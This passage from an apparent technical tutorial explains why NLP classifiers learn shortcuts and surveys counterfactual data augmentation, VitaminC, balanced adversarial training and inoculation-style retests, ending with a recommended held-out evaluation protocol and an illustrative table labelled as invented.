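A linear model that measures x₁ exactly gives it a weight of 1 and gives the shortcut a weight of 0. If the model measures x₁ with an error of variance e, the weights become:

weight of x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2e), weight of x₂ = e / (3 + 2e)

For e = 1 the weights are 0.6 on x₁ and 0.2 on the shortcut, x₂, and for e = 3 they are equal. The shortcut gains weight because it carries information that the model can no longer get from x₁. The researchers argue that a neural classifier's imperfect representation of a text acts like measurement error. A label-changing edit alters x₁ and the label but not x₂, so the shortcut stops predicting the label.

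To test the idea, they replaced words in the training data with random ones. A BERT model trained on intact NLI pairs scored 75.6% on MultiNLI with two labels. The score fell to 53.3% when random words replaced those that people had marked as reasons for the label, and to 70.8% when random words replaced the rest instead. This fits the explanation, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the selected pairs had at least ten marked words and many had fewer unmarked words than marked ones.

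Training on edited text also improved sentiment classification. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,400 film reviews, half of which people had revised to reverse the sentiment. The model scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews and 82.8% on tweets, compared with 80.0% and 72.6% after training on 3,400 ordinary reviews.

The results were worse for NLI. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited pairs helped no more than a similar number of ordinary pairs, and could make models less robust to challenging examples.

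Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training on edited examples can fail. Suppose the edits change only verbs, such as "eating" to "drinking". Number words such as "two" will appear equally often with both labels, just as a shortcut would, so the model learns to ignore them and will miss a change from "two" to "three". In their linear model, training on data where only some of the genuine features were edited is worse than training on unedited data if the remaining genuine features predict the label more strongly than the shortcuts do.

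They checked this by training RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples. Each set contained either ordinary SNLI pairs only, or 700 pairs plus 700 edited versions that all used one kind of edit. The columns show accuracy on each kind of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
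| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Each kind of training generally helped with the edits it covered and hurt performance on the others, but on BoolQ, training on word replacements helped with all five kinds of edit tested.

With the total number of examples fixed, training on more kinds of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI. But the advantage over ordinary SNLI pairs disappeared above about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa, which was better pretrained, did worse with the edited data than with ordinary data (70.1% against 73.8%). The edits also strengthened the shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction, because workers often used negation to write contradictions. On MultiNLI pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

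A training set that only swaps in words like "gravel" would be narrower still. Language models can supply more variety cheaply, with mixed results:

- In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), looser machine-written edits beat crowd workers' minimal edits on most test sets from other sources, but not on texts that people had edited.
- *CREST* (2023) found that adding generated edits equal to 4% of its film-review data helped on every outside test set, whereas at 85% accuracy started to fall.
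- *Macro* (2026) improved accuracy on both of its datasets with edits by Gemma 3 12B, but edits from an earlier method lowered it on both.

Singh's study is a recent example of this kind of training. GPT-4 wrote 703 pairs, each with one valid and one fallacious argument, which were checked by hand. A DeBERTa model fine-tuned only on news comments wrongly flagged 64.0% of the valid arguments in the 300-item test as fallacious. Adding three copies of the pairs to the training data reduced this to 26.7%, and the share of fallacies missed fell from 16.0% to 4.7%. Performance on the original benchmark barely changed.

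The gain is large but may be somewhat overstated. Singh used a single random seed, and chose three copies over one after comparing results that included the 300-item test. Many of the pairs also differ in more than their logic. In one pair, a man hasn't eaten for 12 hours, and the conclusion is either that he is probably hungry or that he must be a terrible guitar player. The fallacious conclusion is also absurd, so a model could learn to flag absurdity instead of bad reasoning. Both Llama models were also more accurate than the fine-tuned model when their prompt defined the labels.

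### Training on evidence that differs in one fact

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) created VitaminC, a fact verification dataset closer to the bread example, in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. They collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, such as the number of Prius cars sold. Where possible, annotators wrote two claims for each edit, one supported by the old sentence and refuted by the new one, and one the other way round. The dataset has about 326,000 claim-evidence pairs from real edits and 163,000 from invented ones.

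An ALBERT model trained on FEVER changed its answer for only 56% of FEVER claims when the evidence changed to contradict its original verdict. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86% and lowered FEVER accuracy by less than one point. A larger ALBERT model improved from 65% to 91%. With the total fixed at 100,000 training examples, a larger share of VitaminC gave better results on two harder test sets, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more data.

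Most of the real edits are believable, so this training may not prepare a model for absurd evidence such as gravel bread. But the design would suit such evidence well. Each evidence sentence supports one claim and refutes another, so its oddness doesn't predict the label.

### Balancing the two kinds of error

Training against oversensitivity can increase undersensitivity, as Chen and colleagues found with synonym swaps. Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of edit. For each training text x, a program creates a version s with synonyms, which should keep the label, and a version a with an antonym, which should change it. The training then minimises:

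ordinary loss + λ × max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and m is a margin. The penalty is zero when the antonym version is at least m further from the original than the synonym version is. The table shows results for BERT on MultiNLI. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack finds an antonym that leaves the answer unchanged | Attack finds synonyms that change the answer |
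|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| Synonyms only | 83.8% | 63.3% | 10.6% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 34.3% | 25.7% |

Balanced training reduced both errors without lowering ordinary accuracy, but it protected less well against synonym swaps than training on synonyms alone. The attacks used the same kinds of word substitution as the training, so the results don't show whether the benefit extends to other edits. A version of this training for absurd text should include the volcano sentence among the texts kept close to the original. Otherwise the model might learn to push anything strange away from the original.

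### The retest

A small trial before a full training run can show why a model fails a challenge set. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes training the model on a small part of the challenge set, then testing it on the rest of that set and on the original test set. If the model does well on both, the original data probably lacked variety. If it still fails on the challenge set, the weakness is probably in the model. If it gets worse on the original test set, the two datasets may conflict, for example because one contains shortcuts that the other lacks.

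The third outcome does occur. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 300 edited examples about tables improved its accuracy on such edits but lowered it on the original test sets. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also warns that a model may learn the challenge set's own artifacts. A convincing retest therefore needs material unlike the training edits:

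1. Divide the seeds before training, and keep all versions of a seed on the same side.
2. Hold out words. If the training edits use "gravel" and "velvet", the retest should use other absurd words.
3. Hold out kinds of edit, such as changed numbers or added negation. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) uses a similar design, which also holds out whole types of test.
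4. Hold out a task. A model trained on edited fact-verification items should also improve on edited NLI items if it has learned something general.
5. Train a comparison model on the same number of extra ordinary examples, and repeat both runs with several random seeds.
6. Report plausible and absurd edits separately, along with the change rate on neutral edits and accuracy on the original texts.
7. Keep one test set unused until every choice is final, including the number of copies or the wording of a prompt.

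The same rules apply to prompts. A tester who writes a prompt while looking at the gravel items should test it on new items and try a few other wordings of the prompt.

Even this can miss a bad solution. Suppose a tester adds 2,000 items with absurd evidence to the training data, all correctly labeled "refuted", and the classifier learns that absurd text means "refuted". The figures below are invented to illustrate a retest with new seeds and new absurd words, here represented by "marble".

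| Evidence | Claim | Correct label | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery, only wheat | wheat | supported | 92% | 92% |
| Bakery, only barley | wheat | refuted | 85% | 86% |
| Bakery, only marble | wheat | refuted | 64% | 97% |
| Volcano, only wheat | wheat | supported | 84% | 9% |
| Bakery, only marble | marble | supported | 71% | 5% |

The classifier learned to respond to absurdity rather than to particular words, so holding out words didn't help. The first three rows make the training look completely successful because the commonsense gap went from 21 points to −11 and accuracy on the original and plausible texts didn't fall.

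The last two rows reveal the shortcut. The marble claim is the more reliable control, because a classifier might learn the narrower rule that an absurd ingredient means "refuted". It would then get the volcano item right but still fail on the marble claim. Its average accuracy on the two marble items is 51%, about the same as guessing.

The solution is to pair each absurd evidence sentence in the training data with two claims, one supported and one refuted, as in VitaminC. The classifier could still learn to answer "refuted" whenever the claim contains an important word missing from the evidence. To check for this, the tester can add items such as the premise "Two poodles are running through a field" with the hypothesis "The dogs are running". "Dogs" is missing from the premise, but the correct label is entailment.
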